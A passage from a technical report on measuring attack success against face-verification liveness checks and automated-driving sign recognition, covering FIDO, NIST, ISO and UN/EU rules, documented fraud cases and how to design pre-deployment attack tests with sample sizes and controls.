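| An artefact, over all types | 210 | 1.4% |
| A transaction, over all types | 2,100 | 0.14% |

The top row is the cautious choice for estimating how often one type of artefact would work on new people. All ten transactions with an artefact show the same face on the same object to the same product, so the nine repeats add little information about photographs of other people.

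Repeated transactions with the same artefact add some information, because the laboratory varies how it presents the artefact. If the correlation between transactions with the same artefact were 0.5, the 150 transactions would provide as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 10%. The certificate doesn't contain the data needed to estimate the correlation.

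Pooling all 14 types gives a much tighter limit of 0.14%, partly because this limit applies to the average success rate over the laboratory's particular mix of types, not to the rate for each type. It also assumes that all 2,100 transactions are independent. The same 15 people appear in every type, so even the 210 artefacts aren't independent trials.

None of these limits covers a silicone mask or a type of artefact not yet invented. ISO/IEC warns that rates for one set of artefacts don't apply to another, that a different tester may get a higher or lower rate, and that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. The iProov certificate is valid until January 2028, three and a half years after the test.

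The FRR of 0.14% suggests that part of the test was larger than the minimum. Level 1 requires only 25 genuine users with ten transactions each, so a single rejection would give an FRR of 0.4%. If the reported figure is a simple proportion, it needs roughly 700 transactions or more. The attack test may have been larger too, in which case the limits in the table are too high. Readers can't tell without the full report, which only the vendor may release.

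### What five tries do to a 4% limit

The FIDO Alliance requires identity verification products to stop a user after five transactions. The laboratory switches this limit off during the test, so IAPAR is a rate for one transaction. If a product accepts 4% of attacks and the transactions are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in at least once is:

1 − 0.96^5 = 18.5%

(This is close to the 18.1% in the table above only by coincidence.) The same calculation gives about 29% for the highest rate the rules allow for a single type, 10 out of 150.

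The transactions probably aren't independent, and if each artefact either always works or never works, the chance of success within five tries stays at 4%. For a product at the limit, the chance is therefore probably between 4% and 18.5%, unless the attacker learns from each failure or switches to another artefact. The laboratory already makes ten transactions with every artefact, so it could measure the five-try rate directly.

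### The dispute over the limit

No maximum IAPAR is obviously right, and the official limits have changed a lot. A 2018 draft of the FIDO rules required less than 20% for most types of artefact and less than 50% for every type. The FIDO Alliance lowered its limit to 7% in 2020, then added an easier level with a limit of 15% in 2021. The easier level still exists for device components, so a buyer who knows only that a phone's face recognition is certified doesn't know which limit it met.

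The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a similar debate about its guidelines for online identity. The 2017 version recommended that products stop at least 90% of attacks of each type, and a 2024 draft proposed an IAPAR below 15%. The liveness vendor FaceTec called a limit of 15% "effectively meaningless" in its reply to the draft, *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*. It argued that an attacker who finds a working method will keep using it, so the success rate in practice will rise far above the test rate. FaceTec asked for a limit of zero.

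FaceTec has a commercial interest in strict rules, but its argument holds against an average over different types of artefact. The argument is weaker against a separate limit for each type, though it still applies if one print or mask works much better than others of its type.

No test can confirm that a product meets a limit of zero. Under such a limit, unless the rules also fixed the size of the test, a vendor could improve its chance of passing by choosing a laboratory that ran fewer attack transactions. A product that accepts one attack in 1,000 has about an 86% chance of getting through 150 independent transactions without an error, but only a 12% chance of getting through 2,100.

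Another commenter had already objected to the 10% acceptance rate implied by the 2017 version, and suggested a limit of 0.1% over at least 1,000 tests and a limit of 5% on rejections of genuine users. Pairing the two limits is sensible, because it stops vendors from meeting the first by rejecting more genuine users. But 1,000 tests are too few to establish a rate of 0.1%. Even if no attack succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 0.3%, and getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials.

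NIST published the final version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in July 2025, after two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025). The final guidelines are stricter than the 2024 draft, but not as strict as FaceTec wanted. One volume covers identity proofing, which establishes who a new user is, and another covers authentication, which checks a returning user.

| Requirement | 2024 draft | Final version |
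|---|---|---|
| Remote identity proofing: IAPAR | Below 15%, mandatory | Below 7%, mandatory |
| Authentication: liveness check for faces | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Authentication: IAPAR | Below 15%, recommended | Below 7%, recommended |
| Authentication: check that the sensor is genuine | Recommended | Recommended |

The proofing volume also requires tests to follow the 2023 ISO/IEC standard, as FaceTec had asked. The volume has no separate overall limit like FIDO's 4%.

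For authentication, NIST allows five consecutive failures before it requires a delay between attempts, or ten if the product has a liveness check that meets the guidelines. At an IAPAR of 7%, an attacker would have about a 30% chance of success in five independent attempts and a 52% chance in ten. The extra attempts are convenient for genuine users, but they reduce the security that the liveness check adds. The actual risk is smaller, because NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, such as the user's own phone, which an attacker would also have to obtain.

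### Injection attacks have requirements but no limit

Even a perfect IAPAR is not evidence that a system resists injection attacks, which bypass the camera. The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the camera, and the FIDO attack tests exclude injection. FIDO's rules for identity verification require the vendor to document its protections against injection. The laboratory checks that the documentation meets the requirement but doesn't test the protections by attacking them. The FIDO Alliance says future versions may include penetration testing.

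NIST requires more in its proofing volume. A provider must use technical controls that give some confidence that the images come from a genuine sensor, for example by detecting a virtual camera. It must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, and test its automated analysis against available forged images and videos. It must record how often the analysis misses a forgery and, if asked, share that rate with the organisations that rely on the provider. Although a provider that accepted 8% of printed photographs would fail, NIST sets no maximum for the rate of missed forgeries, so a provider whose software missed half of them could still meet the requirement to measure and disclose the rate.

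The number may be missing partly because standard tests for injection are new. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), a European technical specification, came out in November 2024. It covers tests with injected media and tests with genuine users, but not presentation attacks, which the older ISO/IEC standard covers. A buyer worried about both kinds of attack therefore needs two sets of results.

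Laboratories have begun to use the specification. In February, iProov (2026) announced that its product was the first to reach the "High" level, in tests by Ingenium, which had earlier tested it for the FIDO certificate. Another laboratory, iBeta, launched its own testing service in June (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026).

An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is further behind. Its first working draft dates from April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and it was still a working draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for 2027. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, the standard builds on the European text and will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block. Weighting makes sense if it reflects the effort an attacker needs,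 but an easy attack that works every time could go unnoticed in a single weighted score, just as it can in an average IAPAR.

The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the NIST guidelines, has published its assessment criteria without waiting for the international standard. The criteria for the proofing volume came out in March 2026, and those for the authentication volume followed a few months later (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*). They turn each NIST requirement into something an assessor can check, but NIST has not set a maximum miss rate for assessors to check against.

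### The cost to genuine users

Genuine users far outnumber attackers in most services. If a million genuine customers and 1,000 attackers use a product with a BPCER of 3% and an IAPAR of 4%, it flags 30,000 customers as attackers and lets 40 attackers in, so the operator will hear much more about the wrongly flagged customers than about the attackers.

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how lighting and automatic image capture affected the results of nine commercial liveness systems on selfies of 634 paid volunteers. All nine systems were passive, meaning that they analysed an image without asking the user to blink or turn their head. NIST's 2023 evaluation of commercial liveness software (NIST IR 8491) hadn't examined the effects of lighting or automatic capture.

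The volunteers used three models of phone under up to three conditions. In office light, a staff member guided them and checked the picture. In low light, staff did the same at 0 to 20 lux. With automatic capture, volunteers followed instructions on the phone without help from staff, in light as bright as in the office condition. The vendors had set their systems for a target BPCER of 1%.

The table shows each system's BPCER on its worst phone.

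| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Systems below 3% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The 3% benchmark comes from earlier tests by the US Department of Homeland Security, which also sponsored this study. Most systems met it in office light, but only System G met it in all three conditions. Even System G's result is uncertain, because only about half the volunteers took part in the low-light test, and a measured rate of 2% among some 317 people is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7% to 4%.

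Testing only in good light can give misleading results. System C made no errors in office light or with automatic capture, but in low light it flagged 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Testing only on the Samsung would have missed most of the problem.

Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results to estimate the effect on a typical system. The estimated BPCER was 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. These estimates are much lower than the plain averages of 4%, 8% and 14%, which a few very poor systems raised. The effect of automatic capture is harder to interpret than the effect of low light, because the light used with automatic capture was warmer and came from a different direction.

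These rates are for single images. A real product might let a user try again, which would help someone who moved during the first picture but probably not someone in a dark room.

Certification may not reveal such problems. FIDO asks laboratories to vary conditions such as lighting and pose when they test genuine users, but it also says the test won't necessarily cover environments that increase false rejects. The NIST guidelines require a false non-match rate of 1% or lower for identity proofing, but this applies only to comparing faces, so a product could meet it while its liveness check turned away many more people.

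Howard and colleagues didn't present any attacks, so their results can't show whether System G is secure. A system that accepted everything would have had a BPCER of zero. Their results do suggest how poor performance with genuine users could weaken security later. An operator whose customers keep getting rejected at night may loosen the liveness check to let them through, and the looser setting would also apply to attackers in good light. An IAPAR measured at the vendor's original setting would then no longer describe the product in use.

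## From attack success to real-world risk

Even if a laboratory measures a product's IAPAR at exactly the settings a bank will use, the bank still can't tell how much fraud to expect. The IAPAR estimates the chance that one attack succeeds. The bank also needs to know how many attacks will come and what each success will cost:

expected harm = attempts × success per attempt × consequence

The number of attempts depends on who wants to attack and how hard the attack is, since few people will spend months on something that earns them little. The consequence is the harm that remains after any intervention, such as a bank reversing a payment or a driver braking.

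### The same product at two attack rates

Suppose a service handles a million verifications a month with the product from the earlier example, which had an IAPAR of 4% and a BPCER of 3%. Each accepted attack costs $500 after recoveries, and each genuine user stopped by mistake costs $2 in staff time. All these figures are invented.

| | 0.1% of verifications are attacks | 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
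| Attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attacks accepted | 40 | 400 |
| Loss from accepted attacks | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Genuine users stopped | 29,970 | 29,700 |
| Cost of stopping them | $59,940 | $59,400 |
| Attackers as a share of everyone stopped | 3.1% | 24.4% |

The laboratory results are the same in both columns, but the larger loss depends on the attack rate. At the lower rate, the service loses three times as much by stopping genuine users as it does to fraud, so it might reasonably loosen the liveness check. At the higher rate, fraud costs more than three times as much as stopping genuine users, so loosening the check would probably be a bad idea.

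Multiplying averages can badly underestimate harm if the most skilled attackers also choose the most valuable targets. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attackers are amateurs who succeed 1% of the time against accounts holding $100, and the other 100 are professionals who succeed 31% of the time against accounts holding $5,000. The overall success rate is still 4%, and the average account under attack holds $590. If every success empties the account, multiplying these averages gives a loss of $23,600, but the expected loss is 9 × $100 + 31 × $5,000, or $155,900. An operator should therefore calculate the harm from each kind of attacker separately and add the results.

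The number of attempts can also change with the success rate. Halving the IAPAR might cut fraud by more than half if attackers go elsewhere, or not at all if they try twice as often.

### From an altered sign to a crash

More has to happen before an attack on a driving system does harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone alters a stop sign that 100 cars with automated driving pass each day. The attack hides the sign in 50% of video frames, but makes the car run the stop line on only 2% of passes. Drivers correct half of these errors, and one in 50 of the rest leads to a crash with crossing traffic:

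100 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02 crashes a day

That is one crash every 50 days. If we used the detector's 50% instead of the 2%, we would predict one every two days. Even a good closed-loop test measures only the 2%. The other probabilities depend on how attentive drivers are and how busy the junction is.

Few studies examine attacks that cause the vehicle itself to fail. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such studies in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their first search returned 9,748 papers, and they ended up with 21. They also filtered by place of publication, so they will have left out some relevant work. A broader review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, covers 237 papers, but 158 of them concern computer vision in general rather than autonomous systems.

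### Documented fraud against face verification

Criminals have defeated face verification for money. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that attackers caused losses of over $77 million by exploiting a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, identifies the target as the Shanghai government's tax system. Two people began the fraud in 2018 and used their access to send invoices from a shell company.

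MITRE calls this an adversarial attack, and AVID files it under adversarial examples. But AVID's description of a hijacked camera fits an injection attack better, and neither account mentions a pattern designed to fool the recognition network. If it was an injection attack, a low IAPAR would not have protected against it. The case also shows that getting past a face check can have large consequences when the attacker can then issue many invoices. Nobody has published the number of failed attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated.

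Police figures have the same limitation. In 2024, CNN reported that, according to Hong Kong police, fraudsters had used deepfakes to trick face recognition at least 20 times in a case involving stolen identity cards, 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. The police did not say how many of those applications and registrations involved a deepfake or how many deepfakes had failed, so an attack success rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

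Fraud can also succeed when the face matcher works correctly. In 2022, US federal prosecutors charged a New Jersey man with claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names, using forged driving licences with his own photograph. His selfie matched the licence because both showed him. The weakness was in the document check, which tests of face matching or liveness don't cover.

An ATLAS entry can describe a test rather than a crime. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a case study in which iProov's own security team got false identities through remote identity checks in a test environment. The case study is evidence that such attacks are feasible, though it comes from a company that sells protection against them. It doesn't show how often criminals use them.

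### Interference with driving systems

The best-documented interference with automated cars on public roads has been much cruder than an adversarial pattern. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of the cars' software. The outcome resembled that of the simulated attacks that made a car freeze.

The trials on production cars show that some adversarial patterns work on some cars, but no published crash investigation or recall appears to attribute a crash to such a pattern, whether on a sign, the road surface or clothing.

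### Crashes without an attacker

Ordinary perception failures, by contrast, have contributed to deaths. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management.

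In the same month, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations in the software that processed camera images. The driver was probably distracted by a game on a phone. The steering error resembles the one in Keen Security Lab's demonstration, in which stickers led a Tesla into the wrong lane, but nobody had tampered with the road in Mountain View.

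The driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles in 2024 after one hit a utility pole, and in 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In the 2024 crash, the software had underestimated how much damage hitting the pole would do, so not all of these failures were errors of detection.

These cases are strong evidence that a vehicle's other systems can fail to correct perception errors, and that a human driver may not correct them in time. Both findings are relevant to attacks, but they don't show that an attack would have the same result, because the errors an attacker can cause may not last as long or may be easier to notice.

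Ordinary failures probably also do more harm at present, because cars meet ordinary conditions all the time. Suppose a car misreads one in 100,000 ordinary signs and half of all altered signs, but only one sign in ten million is altered. Over ten million signs, it would make about 100 ordinary errors and an average of 0.5 errors caused by attacks. These figures are invented, and the share of altered signs would rise quickly if many people began copying a successful attack. An attacker can also choose the most dangerous junction, whereas ordinary errors occur at safe and dangerous places alike.

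### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

The lack of reported crashes caused by attacks is not very reassuring, because investigators often couldn't be expected to recognise an attack. A sticker may look like graffiti, and someone may have removed it before they arrive. If they find a plausible explanation, such as a worn lane line or a distracted driver, they have little reason to look for another. Confirming that a pattern caused the error would also require the car's recorded images and a copy of its software, which normally only the manufacturer has.

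If attacks had caused ten crashes, and investigators had a 10% chance of recognising the cause of each, the chance that they recognised none would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. So a lack of reports would be unsurprising after ten such crashes, but hard to reconcile with hundreds.

Reporting rules are designed for crashes, so they miss most attacks that end harmlessly. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. In 2026 it sought to renew these requirements for three years, in a streamlined form meant to reduce the burden on companies. The reports may never include a car that fails to detect an altered stop sign at an empty junction, or one whose driver brakes in time. Without those cases, nobody can estimate how many attacks are attempted.

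### How vehicle engineers rate an attack

Nobody knows how often attacks will occur, so vehicle engineers commonly rate how difficult they are to carry out instead. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes several ways to do this. One adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack needs. In the standard's example scale, a total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

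The table applies that scale to two invented attacks on a car's sign recognition.

| What the attacker needs | Transfer attack prepared on a public model | White-box attack on the car's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
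| Total and feasibility | 11, high | 35, very low |

This calculation doesn't include the attack success rate. The white-box attack would probably succeed more often, yet it gets the lowest rating because it is so hard to prepare. An evaluator needs both the rating and the success rate, because a high success rate for an attack that almost nobody could prepare may matter less than a modest rate for one that many people could.

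An attack can also quickly become more feasible with no change in the car. If the person who spent six months on the white-box attack publishes a working design, the next attacker needs little time or expertise, and the feasibility rating for copying it could rise from very low to high. Assessors should therefore state whether a rating applies to the first attack or a copy.

Engineers then combine feasibility with impact, which the standard rates separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. The result is a risk value from 1 to 5. These values are ranks, even though the method resembles the formula for expected harm. A risk of 4 is worse than a risk of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the values can't be added up to predict the number of crashes.

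### Where attack tests fit into a safety argument

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Marks that hide a stop sign from a car fall under ISO 21448 if they are ordinary graffiti and under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone painted them to fool the car. The plain-patch control in a physical trial is useful to engineers working under either standard, because each group is responsible for one of the two kinds of error it separates.

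Two other standards address how a developer justifies the claim that a vehicle is safe. UL 4600 covers autonomous products and centres on a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI in road vehicles. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, both emphasise the links between a model's errors and failures of the whole system.

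An attack success rate (ASR) is one piece of evidence in a safety argument. Suppose a developer claims that altered signs will not make the car run a stop line. If the component-level ASR is 50%, the developer also needs evidence that later stages reliably correct the error. Even if the ASR is 0%, the developer needs evidence that the attacks were strong and that the tests covered the conditions on the road. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite Burton's earlier conclusion that a single form of evidence is not enough to assure the safety of machine learning.

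### UN rules for vehicles

Many countries, including those in the EU, require each vehicle type to be approved before manufacturers may sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity part of that approval. Manufacturers must have a system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test their security measures and report regularly on the attacks they detect. The regulation requires sufficient testing but sets no maximum attack success rate. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists plans to amend the regulation for vehicles built in stages by several companies and to review how cybersecurity provisions apply to automated driving.

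In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That standard could be hard to meet when an attack wouldn't fool most people. About 79% of the people Ma and colleagues asked did not mistake their false stop sign for a real one, so a car that braked for it would arguably be doing worse than a competent driver. But the standard doesn't specify which attacks to test or how many failures to allow.

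As of early December 2026, neither of the package's two sets of rules applied automatically everywhere. One is a draft UN regulation for countries that use type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries that don't use type approval, such as the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory has to decide whether to put all or part of it into national law.

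Both rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale. A co-chair of the group that drafted them said they depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft has no single performance threshold.

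The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which it amended in March (European Union, 2026). Approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving system against technical specifications, and the amendment added some for automated valet parking.

### The EU AI Act and its exceptions

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that names adversarial examples. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare an attack success rate and sets no numerical limit.

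Article 15 leaves measurement to later work and asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, aims to inform that work and the standards that would explain what the article's general wording means in practice. The delay in producing standards is one reason the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment that postponed these duties also lets a high-risk system count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products.

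Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because they belong to a group of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply, and Article 15 isn't one of them. It can still affect them indirectly. Under the provisions on the European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109* pages, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules about AI safety components. Those rules could require attack tests, but the Commission wouldn't have to copy Article 15 or set a limit.

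The article also doesn't cover most one-to-one face verification. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance include unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account and entering a secure building. A product that also sorted people by ethnic origin, inferred from their faces, could be high-risk because of that extra function.

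None of these UN or EU rules sets a numerical limit on attack success for driving perception, whereas FIDO and NIST both set one for presentation attacks on face verification. FIDO can enforce its limit because it also fixes the number of people, artefact types and transactions. No comparable set of attacks exists for road signs, pedestrians and lane lines. Without one, a limit would reward manufacturers for choosing weak attacks. Relying on a safety case avoids that problem and lets a manufacturer count the protection that tracking, other sensors and braking provide. But it leaves the manufacturer to choose many of the tests, so two approved cars may have faced very different attacks. Buyers therefore have no common figure for comparing them.

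## Designing, reporting and reading a pre-deployment test

An attack test is much easier to interpret if the developer decides, before the first attack, what to count and which result would stop the release. Suppose a carmaker is about to release a function that recognises stop signs and brakes for them, and a bank a face check for people opening accounts from home.

### The claim and the attacker

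Each company begins by writing down the safety claim it wants to make. "Our sign recognition is robust" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify an attacker, a failure or a rate. The companies settle on these claims:

- **Carmaker:** in daylight and at up to 35 mph, printed material on a stop sign makes the car run the stop line on at most 5% of approaches.
- **Bank:** an impostor who has photographs and video of a customer gets through the face check within five transactions for at most 5% of customers.

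(The 5% keeps the arithmetic simple. A real limit should come from the expected harm, and for a stop sign it would probably be much lower.)

The threat model then defines the attacker. The carmaker assumes someone who can spend a month using public models to prepare prints, but who can't inspect the car's own model or touch the car. The bank assumes someone with a week, $1,000 and full control of their own phone. An attacker who controls the phone can use injection attacks, which a test at the camera would miss. The $1,000 budget excludes a $4,000 silicone mask, and the bank should say so in its test report, because an attacker who expects to steal more than $4,000 might buy one.

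### What counts as a success, and what counts as one trial

A test should define attack success by what the whole product does. In their trials on production cars, Wang and colleagues judged success by what the car displayed when the driver needed the sign. They checked the display after the car passed a speed limit sign, because the cars showed a new limit only then, but before the car passed a stop sign.

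The carmaker is testing a braking function, so an attack succeeds if the car crosses the stop line without stopping first. The safety driver will sometimes brake before anyone knows what the car would have done, so the carmaker also counts an attack as successful if the driver has to brake because the car hasn't started braking by a set distance. For the bank, an attack succeeds if the system accepts the impostor in any of the five transactions.

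Testers should also decide in advance how to handle crashed apps and failed recordings. In its tests with genuine users, the FIDO Alliance lets laboratories exclude data only for reasons that are fixed beforehand and unrelated to the similarity scores.

The independent unit for the bank is the person impersonated. For the carmaker, it is a stop sign at its own site with its own print, so ten drives past one sign count as one unit. The FIDO rules show how much this choice matters. Under them, 25 genuine users with no false rejects count as 25 trials, not as the 250 transactions they made, which gives an 80% upper limit of 6.4%. For false accepts, all 300 pairs of the same 25 people count as trials, which gives a limit of 0.54%. The 6.4% is reasonable, but the 0.54% looks more precise than 25 people can justify, because the pairs share people.

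When some attempts succeed, testers can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the test's own data. In the FIDO method, testers draw people at random, with repeats allowed, and then draw from each person's transactions. They repeat this at least 1,000 times and measure how much the error rate varies. They draw people first because attempts on the same person tend to have similar results. Bootstrapping can't estimate the uncertainty when a test has no errors, because every new sample also has none.

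### Controls

Both companies need three kinds of control.

| Control | Carmaker | Bank | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | An unaltered stop sign at the same site | Genuine customers, and impostors who make no special effort | Ordinary errors |
| Harmless artefact | A plain sticker of the same size in the same place | The same kind of print or screen, showing someone else | Errors that any artefact would cause |
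| Proof that the attack works | The same print, filmed and shown to the model used to prepare it | The same artefact, shown to a face matcher with no liveness check | Badly made artefacts |

Testers can easily forget the last control, but without it a zero success rate is weak evidence of robustness, because a faded print or a poor likeness would also produce one. FIDO requires laboratories to check the quality of each artefact before using it, and suggests trying it on a system whose liveness check is absent or switched off.

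Testers should mix the controls among the attacks in random order. If they drive past all the unaltered signs at noon and all the altered ones at four o'clock, they can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the light.

### Settings and attacks

Both companies then freeze the software version and every setting that affects the result, including the bank's match threshold and the carmaker's tracking and braking settings. The bank also keeps its limit of five transactions, because its claim depends on that limit.

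Next they choose published attacks of several kinds. The carmaker uses stickers that hide the sign, stickers that make it look like another sign, and printed covers for the whole sign. The bank uses printed photographs, displayed video, paper masks and injected video. Both should also run adaptive attacks on the separate models with full internal access, even though their assumed attackers don't have it. The developer can easily provide that access, and the results show how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

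No test can cover every combination of distance, angle, light and weather. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, had more than 5,400 possible configurations, and its developers tested 100 of them. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each factor into equal slices and samples from every slice. This is a good way to find conditions in which a detector is weak, but the average attack success rate over such a sample isn't the rate on real roads, where some conditions are far more common than others.

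A test should keep the attack the same while the conditions change. Yuan and Zhang judge a patch by whether the same print works across different views, since an attacker can't reprint it for every passing car. A test that lets the pattern change between views gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage.

### Sample size and the result that blocks release

The table shows how many independent trials a 95% upper limit requires.

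| Successful attacks | Trials for a limit of 10% | Trials for 5% | Trials for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

For a limit of 5% on the attack success rate, the smallest test is 59 trials with no successes, but a good product can easily fail it. If the true success rate is 1%, the product has only a 55% chance of passing. That chance rises to 76% if the test allows one success in 93 trials, and to 87% if it allows two in 124.

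The bank can recruit people fairly cheaply, so it plans to impersonate 124 people and allow two successes. It will try four kinds of attack on each person, with up to five transactions per attack, for a maximum of 2,480 transactions. FIDO's standard test has 2,100 transactions, spread over 15 people and 14 types of artefact. The bank's plan is better for estimating how many customers are vulnerable, but worse for finding an unusual artefact that works. The bank counts a person as impersonated if any of the four attacks succeeds, because a real attacker can choose which one to use.

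The company has to choose a plan before testing and keep to it. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials to a fixed-size test after seeing its results invalidates its error rate. Suppose the carmaker plans 59 trials, sees one successful attack, and adds 34 more trials to try to pass under the plan that allows one success in 93. A car with a true failure rate of 5% would have a 7.5% chance of passing overall, compared with just under 5% under either plan alone.

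Finally, each company writes down which results would block the release. The bank won't launch if attackers impersonate more than two of the 124 people, or if the liveness check flags more than 3% of genuine presentations. The carmaker won't release its function if the car crosses the line without stopping at any of the 59 altered signs. Without a written rule, a team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away failures.

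### When road trials can't reach these numbers

Road trials are slow. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs past each of their signs would take at least ten hours per car. They worried about changing light, but this matters less if a claim covers all daylight. Testers can spread the runs over several days, measure the light and shuffle the order of the signs. But they still need many sites, and staff at each one. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test on closed roads that needed three people: one to operate the vehicle, one to watch for pedestrians and hold a remote emergency brake, and one to handle the attack equipment.

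The carmaker can reduce the number of road trials by splitting its claim into two parts. If the car runs the line, then either the detector found the sign too late, or it found the sign in time and something else went wrong:

chance of running the line ≤ chance of late detection + chance of running the line after timely detection

To estimate an upper limit on the chance of late detection, the carmaker films 299 approaches to different altered signs, with a person driving, and runs the recordings through the detector. If the detector is never late, the upper limit is 1%. To estimate the chance that the car fails to stop after detecting a sign in time, the carmaker uses 2,995 ordinary approaches in which the car found an unaltered sign in time. If the car always stopped, the upper limit is 0.1%. Adding the two gives an upper limit of 1.1% on the chance that the car fails to stop at an altered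 sign. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

This calculation assumes that the attack makes no further difference once the detector has found the sign in time. That could be wrong if, for example, the sticker also makes the car misjudge its distance from the sign. The carmaker should state the assumption in its test report and check it with some full road trials. Twenty trials would be enough to expose a serious error in the assumption but not to confirm the 1.1% figure, because twenty trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 14%.

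Another approach is to run some trials both on the road and in a simulator, and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this estimate for robot arms:

estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired runs

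Suppose the simulated car runs the line in 4% of 2,000 attacked approaches. The carmaker repeats 60 other simulated approaches on a test track. The simulated car fails in three of these, and the real car fails in the same three and three more. The simulator therefore understates the failure rate by five percentage points. Adding this to the 4% gives a corrected estimate of 9%, plus or minus about 5.6 points. The 60 track runs alone would give 10%, plus or minus 7.6 points.

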